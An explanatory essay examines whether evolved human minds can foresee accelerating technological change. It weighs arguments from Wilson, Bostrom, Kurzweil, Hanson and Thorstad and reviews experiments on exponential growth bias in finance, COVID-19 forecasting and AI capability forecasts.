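# Whether Humans Can Anticipate Accelerating Technological Change

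## The argument from human evolution

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines and techniques will exist, when they will arrive, how quickly they will improve and how they will affect people. Anyone who builds a power station, funds a laboratory or picks a trade to learn relies on such a forecast. These forecasts have a mixed record. One explanation for the failures is that human minds evolved among tools that hardly changed, which left people poorly equipped to foresee rapid technological change. Some writers even compare humanity to the animals that lived before a great asteroid impact and could not have known it was coming.

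The explanation starts from two time scales. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Industrial technology, meaning steam engines, factories and what followed them, is about 250 years old, which is less than 0.1% of that span. At 25 years to a generation, some 12,000 generations of humans have lived, and only the last ten of them have known industry. An article on the site of the Genetic Literacy Project counts 20 years to a generation, arrives at 15,000, and calls the world that each of them experienced "remarkably static". (Its worry is whether societies can absorb fast change, which is a different matter from whether anyone can see it coming.)

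The ratio alone proves little. Cars are more recent than steam engines, yet most adults learn to drive within a few months. The argument needs further steps to show that recent changes are unforeseeable.

### The premises

1. Natural selection shaped human minds in surroundings where tools hardly changed within a lifetime.
2. People therefore expect, by intuition, that the future will continue the present.
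3. Nothing that people learn for themselves or inherit from their culture makes up for this expectation.
4. So people will fail to foresee fast technological change.

Anticipating a technology can mean foreseeing that it is possible, when it will arrive, how fast it will improve and spread, or what it will do to society, and a person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gives two examples in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which supplies part of the argument from evolution. In the first, engineers in the mid-1980s doubted that the Internet would ever matter much. It already existed, but it had only tens of thousands of nodes, and they missed what followed from that number doubling every year. In the second, Kurzweil and a Nobel laureate debated self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule. They agreed that such machines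 were possible and would take about a century of work at the pace of the day. The laureate concluded that the machines were a hundred years away, while Kurzweil estimated twenty-five years because he expected the pace to keep rising.

### Who holds which part

Biologists speak of an evolutionary mismatch when a trait that evolved under past conditions works badly in present ones. The psychologist Robert Ornstein and the biologist Paul Ehrlich applied the idea to public affairs in *New World, New Mind*. The Theosophical Society's review quotes them on the "evolutionary mismatch" between our mental machinery and the modern world. According to Kirkus Reviews, they argue that minds still work as they did 20,000 years ago, reacting quickly to short-term threats in a stable environment, while problems such as acid rain need "slow reflexes".

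The best-known version of this argument is a remark by the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson, which circulates in several wordings. It goes back at least to 9 September 2009, when Wilson appeared with James Watson at Harvard's Sanders Theatre. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. Wilson answered yes, "if we are honest and smart", but said the obstacle was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He repeated the remark in a lecture on biodiversity the following April, according to Harvard Gazette's *Settle down, warns E. O. Wilson* (2010). His 2012 book *The Social Conquest of Earth* has "Stone Age emotions" instead of "paleolithic emotions" on page 7, in a passage quoted in the blogger Milan's *Star Wars civilization* (2013).

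In all of these places Wilson is talking about self-control, not forecasting. His point is that people with old appetites have acquired new powers. He comes closest to a claim about foresight in an interview about the 2012 book, reposted on the blog Exopermaculture, where he adds that technology is dragging people forward in ways that are "totally unpredictable". But he doesn't explain why Paleolithic emotions would make it unpredictable, and someone could have such emotions and still read a graph correctly. In a passage that OpenMind reproduces, Wilson also speaks of a "Paleolithic Curse", his name for genetic adaptations that served hunter-gatherers well for millions of years. This is evolutionary mismatch in the plain sense, and it gives the first premise an eminent supporter but does little to support the others.

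The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closer to the third premise. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he writes of events that would destroy humanity or permanently cripple its prospects: "We have not evolved mechanisms, either biologically or culturally, for managing such risks." His reason is that people learn to handle dangers by trial and error, which is impossible with a disaster that ends the species. He thinks our intuitions have been trained by dangers such as wild animals and poisonous foods, but also by car accidents, Chernobyl and AIDS. He therefore distinguishes disasters that people have survived many times from disasters that have never happened, rather than Stone Age dangers from industrial ones. On his account, culture can teach people to deal with a modern hazard as long as it recurs and leaves survivors.

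Bostrom also writes about managing risks, which is different from foreseeing them. In his own example, people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it happened anyway. Most of his paper lists catastrophes that future technologies might cause, which implies that he thinks such things can be foreseen at least in part.

Kurzweil holds the second premise outright. He argues that most long-range forecasts underestimate future developments because forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view of history, assuming that change will continue at the pace they have experienced most recently. He cites *Time* magazine's 2003 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure, where he reports that virtually every speaker used the progress of the past fifty years as the model for the next fifty. But his explanation is mathematical and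 does not involve evolution. A short enough stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so change appears linear to anyone who judges by recent experience.

He does not accept the third premise either. He writes that exponential growth surprises only someone who does not carefully follow its trajectory. His account of history includes a case of culture changing the default. He says that people a thousand years ago expected the future to be much like the present, whereas people today expect steady progress. If that shift happened, people learned it, because genes cannot have produced it in forty generations.

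### Three kinds of growth

"The future will continue the present" can mean several things, which lead to very different forecasts. A measure of a technology might grow linearly, gaining the same amount each year. It might grow exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, so that it doubles at regular intervals. Or its growth might accelerate, which here means that the percentage rises and the doublings come closer together.

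| Year | Adds 10 a year | Grows 10% a year | Grows 10% in the first year, then two points more each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 192 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 563 |

At a steady 10%, the quantity doubles every 7.3 years. In the last column, the first doubling takes about 5.2 years and the next about 3.4.

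After two years the three curves lie within about three points of one another. Real measurements are rarely that exact, so a computer program with two years of slightly noisy readings could not tell the curves apart either. Early forecasting is therefore hard partly because the data are ambiguous. By the tenth year they no longer are, so a person who still draws a straight line is making a mistake that more careful work would correct, and only this later kind of failure is evidence about human minds.

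The table also separates several forecasts that the word "continuity" can describe. A no-change forecast, which predicts that the quantity stays where it is, gives 100 for year ten. The linear intuition Kurzweil describes gives 200. Trend extrapolation, which projects the past percentage rate forward, gives 259. If the true curve is the accelerating one, all three are too low, and even trend extrapolation gives less than half the correct value. Strictly, a mind formed among unchanging tools should make the no-change forecast, but Kurzweil observes that modern people make the linear one. The evolutionary premise and his premise therefore lead to different forecasts, even though both are called continuity.

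The idea that people evolved to expect a stable environment has a similar problem. *More on brains*, a post by the publisher Island Press, describes nervous systems as built to treat the environmental background as constant, to better notice sudden changes such as an approaching predator. On this account, people miss gradual change. Technological change is fast on the timescale of the species but slow on that of a nervous system, since a quantity that grows by 10% a year grows by less than 0.03% a day. The mismatch argument then survives in a modified form, in which people would be bad at noticing steady, compounding change but might easily notice a sudden breakthrough.

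### What people inherit besides instinct

The argument depends most on its third premise. If learning can correct a faulty intuition, then the age of the intuition hardly matters.

Humans evolved a general capacity for thinking ahead. In *The Evolution of Foresight* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis call it mental time travel, the ability to relive particular past events and imagine particular future ones. They treat the two as a single faculty. They argue that natural selection can favor memory only for what it contributes to later survival, so the ability to remember episodes must have evolved because it helped our ancestors plan. They reviewed studies of other species and found no convincing evidence of the same faculty, but that finding is disputed. In the same year, Nicola Clayton's group at Cambridge reported that western scrub-jays stored food in a compartment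 where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Still, no one seriously doubts that humans think much further ahead than other animals do.

The human capacity for mental time travel is evidence against the claim that natural selection left people without foresight, but it helps less with anticipating technology than it seems to. On Suddendorf and Corballis's account, people imagine the future by recombining pieces of the remembered past. This works well for planning next winter's food or anticipating a rival's ambush. It works less well for a quantity that will grow larger than anything anyone has experienced, because people have no memories of anything that size to draw on. Mental time travel may therefore help explain why people intuitively expect continuity, but they can also use it to question that intuition.

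The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argues in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can test variants only in the world, where the variants live or die. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. An engineer, for example, can consider and reject a dozen designs in an afternoon. If so, the pace of natural selection does not determine how far human expectations could have adapted in the ten generations since the start of industry, even though that is far too little time for natural selection to rebuild a brain.

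Vinge thought foresight would fail once technology produced intelligence greater than human, which he expected to happen. He argued that people would then have to discard their existing models, since they would be in the position of animals trying to anticipate humans. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". His argument concerns the limits of any mind faced with a more intelligent one, so it does not depend on how humans evolved.

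People also inherit each other's work. The psychologist Michael Tomasello described human culture as a ratchet, in which each generation keeps what the last one learned and adds to it, so that people come to know and do things no individual could have worked out alone. Other animals learn from one another, but they show little or none of this accumulation. Arithmetic, written records and interest tables all accumulated in this way. Anyone who can multiply can calculate the last column of the table above without an intuitive sense of accelerating growth.

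Research on cultural evolution also shows when this inheritance should weaken. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of when copying others is beneficial, found that copying works best when the environment changes too fast for genes to adapt but slowly enough that the previous generation's knowledge is still useful. When conditions change a great deal within one lifetime, the elders' advice becomes outdated. This is a more exact version of Bostrom's worry, and it applies directly to fast technological change. It applies to inherited content, such as which crop to plant or which trade has a future, but inherited methods last longer. The formula for compound growth stayed correct after the steam engine, and a method for measuring past growth rates works for solar panels as it did for canals.

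So the premise is false if it means that culture provides no tools for anticipating accelerating change. It could still be true in the weaker sense that most people, including experts, do not use these tools unless prompted, or use them and then distrust the answer. That claim has to be tested by observing people, because reasoning about the Pleistocene cannot settle it.

### Whether technology is accelerating

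A forecaster who expects continuity will err more or less badly depending on which column of the table the world follows. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson took estimates of total world economic output over two million years and looked for the simplest set of exponential curves that would add up to them. In the May 2000 revision, four curves fitted with an average error of 1.8%. The last column below converts his doubling times into growth per generation.

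| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Growth in one 25-year generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | under 0.01% |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 2% |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | 1730 | 35% |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than threefold |

The first two rows are the best quantitative support that the evolutionary argument has. For nearly all of the species' history, a person who expected the world's productive powers to stay as they were would have been right to within a rounding error over a lifetime, and even a farmer in Roman Egypt would have had little to notice. (Output is a rough stand-in for technology, admittedly. Hanson reasons that before modern times better techniques mostly fed more people, so that population tracked ability.)

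In this picture, the growth rate is steady within each mode and rises from one mode to the next. Some sectors are always growing fast, but almost all of them follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off as they run up against the size of the surrounding economy. Very rarely, one of them changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match. Hanson then considers what another such change would look like. Under a second model, which he prefers because it lets one mode blend gradually into the next, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next mode. By December, in the abstract of his final version, Hanson gave the doubling time "in days" and wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" it.

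Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted using only data up to 1900. The four-curve model predicts that world output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he prefers predicts 22-fold growth, mainly because it places the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. The four-curve model's accuracy deserves some suspicion, since Hanson knew the whole series when he settled on four curves, and a forecaster in 1900 would have had no particular reason to choose that number. Still, both predictions, though too low, are far closer than a no-change forecast would have been.

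The underlying numbers are weak. The economist Brad De Long derived the figure for world output in 4700 BC from population estimates, which are themselves partly conjecture. In the discussion under the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the builder of another long-run growth model concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. No one disputes that the economy grew faster in the industrial era than in the farming era. It is much harder to say whether growth rose in steps or accelerated smoothly, and a forecast of doubling times in weeks assumes that it rose in steps.

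Kurzweil's claim is stronger than Hanson's in one respect, because he thinks the rate of progress is already doubling every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives 20 years' worth in the first, 40 in the second and so on, for a total of 20,460. He also describes the acceleration as twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, then the same again in seven. *Appendix L*, a critique of Kurzweil on the website of the historian Michael Bess, points out that if the intervals kept shrinking this way, the fifteenth cycle, about 27 years out, would have to fit the technical change of the entire twentieth century into roughly eight hours. This rules out the halving intervals, but a rate that doubles every ten years does not accelerate that sharply.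 The larger problem is that the claim is easy to believe but hard to check, because no one can measure a "year of progress".

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the fullest case for doubting growth of this kind. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) begins by distinguishing relative from absolute growth, which much of the discussion confuses. Going from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is growth at a constant *relative* rate, and it accelerates only in absolute terms. Exponential growth is therefore not accelerating growth in the sense of the last column above. Thorstad adds that periods of real acceleration tend to end. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

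His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than sixty percent, while growth in crop yields fell by fifteen percent. Even Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added enough money and labour to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity.

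Thorstad argues against the idea that artificial intelligence will improve itself explosively. He expressly sets aside weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth serious consideration, so his paper is not a direct reply to Hanson. It is still relevant to whether people can anticipate accelerating change, and the Moore's law case provides evidence on both sides. Falling research productivity is a reason to doubt that growth rates will keep *rising*. But chips still improved by a roughly constant percentage for over four decades, and anyone who expected linear progress would have badly underestimated that growth.

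Broad economic statistics also point to a slowdown. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon found that American productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970 and much more slowly from then to the mid-2010s, except for about a decade around the turn of the century. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* considers both the long record of acceleration and the recent stagnation, and finds it unclear which a forecaster should weigh more heavily.

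Whether growth has accelerated depends on the period. It has certainly accelerated over the past ten thousand years. Over the past fifty, growth in the leading industrial country's economy has not accelerated, at least through the mid-2010s, though some technologies have grown exponentially for decades. The argument from evolution requires only the middle column of the table, because a person with linear intuitions will underestimate any technology that keeps growing by a constant percentage, even if that percentage never rises. The same person will *overestimate* a technology that has reached the flat part of its S-curve, and someone who extrapolates the earlier trend will overestimate it by more.

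### What the argument predicts

If people fail to anticipate accelerating change because of evolved mental limits that all humans share, errors should be common among specialists as well as the public, and in the eighteenth century as well as the twenty-first. If some people or methods repeatedly did well, for reasons that others could copy, that would suggest that the others lack skill or information. A few lucky guesses among thousands would not be evidence of this.

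The errors should also run towards underestimation. People should declare technologies impossible that turn out to be possible, set arrival dates too late, and judge growth and social effects too small. Random errors would not support the argument, since any forecaster facing an uncertain future makes mistakes in both directions. Kurzweil complicates this prediction because he thinks people overestimate what can be done in the short term, when they leave out necessary details, and underestimate the long term, when they ignore compounding. He cites the railway mania of the 1830s and the Internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 as cases of excess. A finding that forecasts run too high at five years and too low at fifty would fit his view. It would only partly fit the evolutionary argument, because a mind that expects continuity has no obvious reason to overestimate short-term change.

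Finally, the errors should resist training. Resistance to training distinguishes an evolved limitation from ordinary ignorance, and the third premise depends on it. Most of the error should remain after people are taught how compounding works, paid for accuracy or shown their past mistakes. If an hour of instruction or a pocket calculator removes it, then the 12,000 generations explain only why the first guess is bad. This prediction is easiest to test on exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become, because an experimenter can fix the true curve in advance and change one condition at a time.

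## Experiments on how people extrapolate exponential growth

The earliest published experiment on the bias appears to be Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They showed people an index for five successive years, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so if that growth continues, the answer is about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half that.

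*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) restates a simple model that fitted the answers. A quantity that follows *y = e^(bx)* multiplies by *e^b* each year, but people answer as if it multiplied by *αe^(βb)*. α is a person's general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the true exponent that the person takes into account. Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would be right. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs.

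In the series above, *b* is 1. A person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and ends up at about 400. With the β for graphs, the answer is about 180. Both are below the straight-line answer of 613, which comes from adding the last year's rise of 93 five more times. An α of 1.1, which is nearer to what some participants showed, raises the first answer to about 650. When participants extrapolated year by year, they used the same multiplier at every step. So "linear thinking", the usual label for the bias, describes the size of these answers better than how people reached them.

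*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and presents it as a case of experienced researchers themselves underestimating exponential dynamics, which is a reason not to treat 0.20 as a constant of human psychology. Other researchers have found errors in the same direction with different tasks, so that finding doesn't depend on this one study.

Wagenaar and Timmers then looked for a way to present exponential growth that ordinary people would understand, and tested whether more data would help. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), they gave 128 psychology students at Leiden three, five or seven points from the same stretch of the same curve. The students underestimated the growth, and more points made their estimates worse. Those who saw three points gave estimates about three times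 as high as those who saw seven. A proposed explanation is that people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when there are more values in between. In 1979, Wagenaar and Timmers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading across a pond. People still underestimated the growth, and again did worse with more observations. Someone who follows a technology week by week might likewise underestimate its growth more than someone who looks once a year, but this is only a guess by analogy.

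### A worked example

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every period. Someone sees it go from 100 to 200 and expects another 100 each period.

| Period | Doubling quantity | Straight-line guess | True value divided by guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 2 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 600 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1,100 | 93 |

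After ten periods, the guess is too low by 101,300, or a factor of 93. Even a person who watches for three periods first, then adds the latest gain of 400 for each remaining period, predicts 3,600 for period ten, which is still too low by a factor of 28.

The size of the error depends heavily on how many doublings participants have to project. A researcher who asks about two doublings will report a much smaller bias than one who asks about ten, even if the participants reason in the same way. The percentages in the studies below are therefore hard to compare.

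### Loans, savings and confidence

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in survey answers about loans and compared it with what the same households did with their money. People tended to underestimate the interest rate that a set of repayments implies. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics.

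If someone borrows $1,000 and repays it in twelve monthly instalments of $100, paying $200 in charges, the intuitive answer is that the interest rate is 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Much of this gap comes from the shrinking balance and would exist without compounding, so loan questions are a less precise measure of exponential growth bias than number series are.

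In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), McKenzie and Liersch found that most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years. At 5% annual interest, a single deposit grows sevenfold in that time, but someone who assumes it earns the same amount of interest each year would expect it only to triple.

People who knew they were bad at extrapolating exponential growth could ask for help or use a spreadsheet. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants overrated both their own answers to questions about exponential growth and how well they would do with a spreadsheet. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) reports that when participants were offered arithmetic help at a price, the amount they would pay had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers.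 These results matter more for the argument from evolution than the bias itself does, because a correctable error still does damage if people don't notice that they need the correction.

### Forecasting an epidemic

In March 2020, coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted that month with American participants. In one, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Because they overestimated the early numbers, a tendency to play down the epidemic can't alone explain their errors.

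In the other two studies, some participants read a three-sentence warning meant to correct the error. It said that many people wrongly imagine cases growing at a steady pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. These participants' estimates curved upwards more than the comparison group's, but still fell short of the real curve. The comparison group wasn't given the doubling time, so some of the improvement may have come from that fact rather than from the lesson about growth.

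The final study avoids this problem. All participants were given the current number of cases and the doubling time, and estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half answered immediately. The other half first made four intermediate estimates, for dates three days apart, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as large as the first group's. They were also more willing to support social distancing and a lockdown, although the statistical evidence for this effect was much weaker (p = 0.024, against p < 0.0001 for the estimates).

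In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures in the times of COVID-19* (2020), Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar asked 334 participants from 43 countries to make forecasts from real data and paid a bonus for accuracy. Participants saw three weekly case counts from an unnamed country and predicted the next two. The researchers used counts from both an early and a later stretch of each outbreak.

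| Stretch of the outbreak | Week | Actual cases (average of four countries) | Median prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early | 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later | 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later | 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

The researchers measured bias as the share of growth, on a logarithmic scale, that a prediction missed. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of no change scores 1. The median was 0.42 for week four and 0.46 for week five. People expected growth to speed up, but not by enough. In the early period, the actual increase from week four to week five was 5.9 times the previous week's increase. The median participant expected it to be about twice the previous week's increase, while linear growth would have made the two increases equal.

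Banerjee and colleagues chose the four countries, Germany, the United States, France and Spain, because the virus had hit them hard. Many outbreaks that look similar after three weeks die out, or slow down when governments act. A participant who allowed for this would have scored as biased on these four, so the measured bias could reflect caution as well as bad arithmetic. In an experiment that Banerjee and colleagues describe, Thiemo Fetzer and colleagues removed the uncertainty by inventing a disease. Each newly infected person infects two others the next day and then stops being contagious. Starting from one case, the total reaches 31 on day five, 1,023 on day ten and over a million on day twenty. The median answers still lay close to a straight line, so uncertainty about real epidemics cannot fully explain the bias.

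Banerjee and colleagues also asked participants about hand-washing, masks and other precautions. People with a larger bias reported taking fewer precautions, but bias in the paid forecasts, on its own, explained less than 1% of the variation. It explained about 2% of the variation in whether people tolerated violations by others. Both results are correlations, and the authors make no definite claim that the bias caused the behaviour.

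### Forecasting AI

In *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bonner describe two experiments about artificial intelligence with several hundred American participants. They report that people underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias, and that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves.

Miscalculating exponential growth and rejecting a correct calculation are different failures. If someone thinks that a measure of AI ability doubles every two years and now stands at a quarter of the human level, they should expect parity in four years. If they say "twenty years" because they never worked through the doublings, they have shown exponential growth bias. If they work through the doublings, get four years and still say it won't happen, better arithmetic would not change their mind. Meikle attributes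 this refusal to motivated reasoning, in which people conclude that machines won't overtake them because they don't want that to happen.

The claim about underestimation needs an assumption that the number-series experiments did not. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in twenty years, so a low forecast is an error only if progress continues exponentially, as Meikle expects. The claim about refusal depends less on that assumption because it compares people's conclusions with their own predictions. But a person can accept a growth rate for now and expect it to fall before the alarming date arrives. Refusal is evidence of wishful thinking only to the extent that people refuse unwelcome conclusions more readily than welcome ones that need the same amount of extrapolation.

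In the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, Meikle illustrates the bias with a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. The article gives the penny's final value as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times more. The penny's value passes a billion dollars at the 37th doubling.

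### What reduces the error

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment from late March 2020 with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. Each student agreed not to use a calculator and received one of four versions of a problem about a hypothetical country with 974 cases of a disease.

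| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Students who underestimated the growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

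Giving students doubling times raised their median answer seventeenfold, but it was still only about a quarter of the correct number. When students were asked when cases would reach a given number, instead of how many cases there would be, their median answer was exactly right at 30 days, though individual students could still be far off in either direction. Extending the first-day increase of 253 cases in a straight line would have given almost 4,000 days, so the students who answered 30 were not extrapolating linearly.

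Schonger and Sele also asked students what measures such as social distancing would achieve if they cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The measures would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 when the question used growth rates and 82,000 when it used doubling times. Students did much better when asked how many days the country would gain before reaching a million cases. The correct answer was about 50, and the median estimates were 60 with growth rates and 50 with doubling times. This is encouraging for technology forecasting, where "when will it reach this level?" is an ordinary question.

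People also extrapolate better when the series is inverted, so that it falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which leads to 3 after five more years. The median β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were right. Most of the change in a falling series occurs in the numbers already shown, and the answer can't go below zero. People can restate many kinds of technical progress as falling series, for example by tracking the price of a calculation instead of the number of calculations per dollar.

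People predict exponential growth less accurately from graphs than from tables. Wagenaar and Timmers report this for their earlier experiments, and Banerjee and colleagues found it again when they randomly assigned people to see either raw case numbers or a graph. The exception is a graph with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), a study of 122 participants, underestimation was most pronounced on ordinary axes, while predictions on logarithmic axes came close to the target. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended linear trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. A logarithmic axis thus helps people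 who can read it, because they only have to extend a straight line.

Teaching people to avoid the bias has had mixed results. Schonger and Sele cite partial success by Lammers and colleagues and in a field experiment on compound interest in China, but almost no effect in two studies of financial decisions, one of them with American college students. Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. Among the students in Schonger and Sele's own experiment who had to name a number of cases, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times believed that other people's guesses were too low, but most of them had already guessed too low themselves. Paying people for accuracy doesn't remove the error either.

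The bias persists despite warnings, money and some kinds of instruction, but it weakens when the problem is presented differently. The argument from evolution predicts this persistence, but it is harder to reconcile with the students who answered "30 days", because they had the same brains and schooling as those who answered "15,000 cases".

### Evolved or untaught

These studies show that the bias is common and persistent, but not that it evolved. The participants were mostly university students and paid online volunteers, and the researchers did not compare them on any inherited trait. An evolved expectation of continuity would produce such errors, but so would the difficulty of multiplying by 1.26 thirty times in one's head.

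Some evidence suggests that the error comes before schooling. Banerjee and colleagues cite work in which children too young for kindergarten already had difficulty telling linear from non-linear processes. But this doesn't show that the error has an evolutionary origin, since young children also can't do long division.

Other evidence suggests that culture shapes the error. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2008) compared how Western adults and the Mundurucu, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, place numbers along a line. The Mundurucu tended to space them logarithmically, so that equal ratios took up equal distances, whereas Western adults used a linear scale. If the logarithmic habit is older, people learn the linear scale at least partly from school, which nearly reverses the evolutionary explanation. Schonger and Sele cite this research but caution that using a logarithmic scale need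 not make logarithmic problems easy.

Experience with exponential growth has no consistent effect on the bias. Lammers and colleagues cite a finding from Israel that living through the hyperinflation of the early 1980s made people more receptive to information that corrects the bias. Banerjee and colleagues found something closer to the opposite: participants from countries with at least 1,000 coronavirus cases made larger errors than those from countries with fewer than 100, a result they call perplexing. In their study of Americans, Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated the virus's growth by more than liberals did. The researchers connect this to President Trump's early remarks about the virus. A limit shared by all humans may still contribute to the bias, but it can't explain why conservatives made larger errors than liberals.

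People have also long known about the error. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele retell the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, doubling on each square. The request sounds modest, and the ruler agrees. Dante alluded to the doubling of the chessboard in the *Paradiso* seven centuries ago. People have passed down the warning, but a warning alone does little, as the results from the Swiss students show.

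In experiments, people who guess without tools usually underestimate how large a growing quantity will become, but many do much better when they have to name a date or work in steps. "Inability" is therefore too strong a word in the physicist Albert Bartlett's claim that "our inability to understand the exponential function" is the greatest shortcoming of the human race. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) quotes Bartlett and suggests that AI may be another example.

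### From number series to technology forecasts

The experimenters wanted to measure intuition, so they limited participants' ability to calculate. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants not to apply formal mathematical rules and allowed 30 seconds for each problem. In the experiment on the number of data points, students had 20 seconds. Professional technology forecasters, however, can use a spreadsheet to do the multiplication.

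The forecaster's harder problem is choosing which curve to use, which the experimenters had already done for their participants. Wagenaar and Timmers asked what value a process would reach "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", which makes the exponential answer correct by stipulation. Uninhibited growth is not guaranteed for real technologies. Schonger and Sele list the adoption of new technologies among the processes that exponential models describe, but only "for some periods of time". So while a low guess about a number series is a mistake, one about a technology may instead be a reasonable bet that growth is about to slow.

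The bias can still affect forecasters in two ways. First, they may never do the calculation. Lammers and colleagues note that the bias also appears in people with mathematical training or relevant experience, and that the people who apply linear thinking most consistently are especially sure of their forecasts. That confidence gives them little reason to check. Second, forecasters may do the calculation but disbelieve the result, as Meikle and Bonner's participants did with growth rates they had chosen themselves. Experts have also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but a forecast that was too low doesn't show whether the forecaster skipped the calculation, distrusted the result or expected the trend to slow.

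## Species facing asteroid impacts, and human planetary defence

The participants in the number-series experiments had everything they needed to answer correctly. The asteroid comparison is based on the more pessimistic claim that some events are so unlike anything in a species' past that nothing in its biology could warn it. On this view, people facing fast technological change are like the dinosaurs just before the impact.

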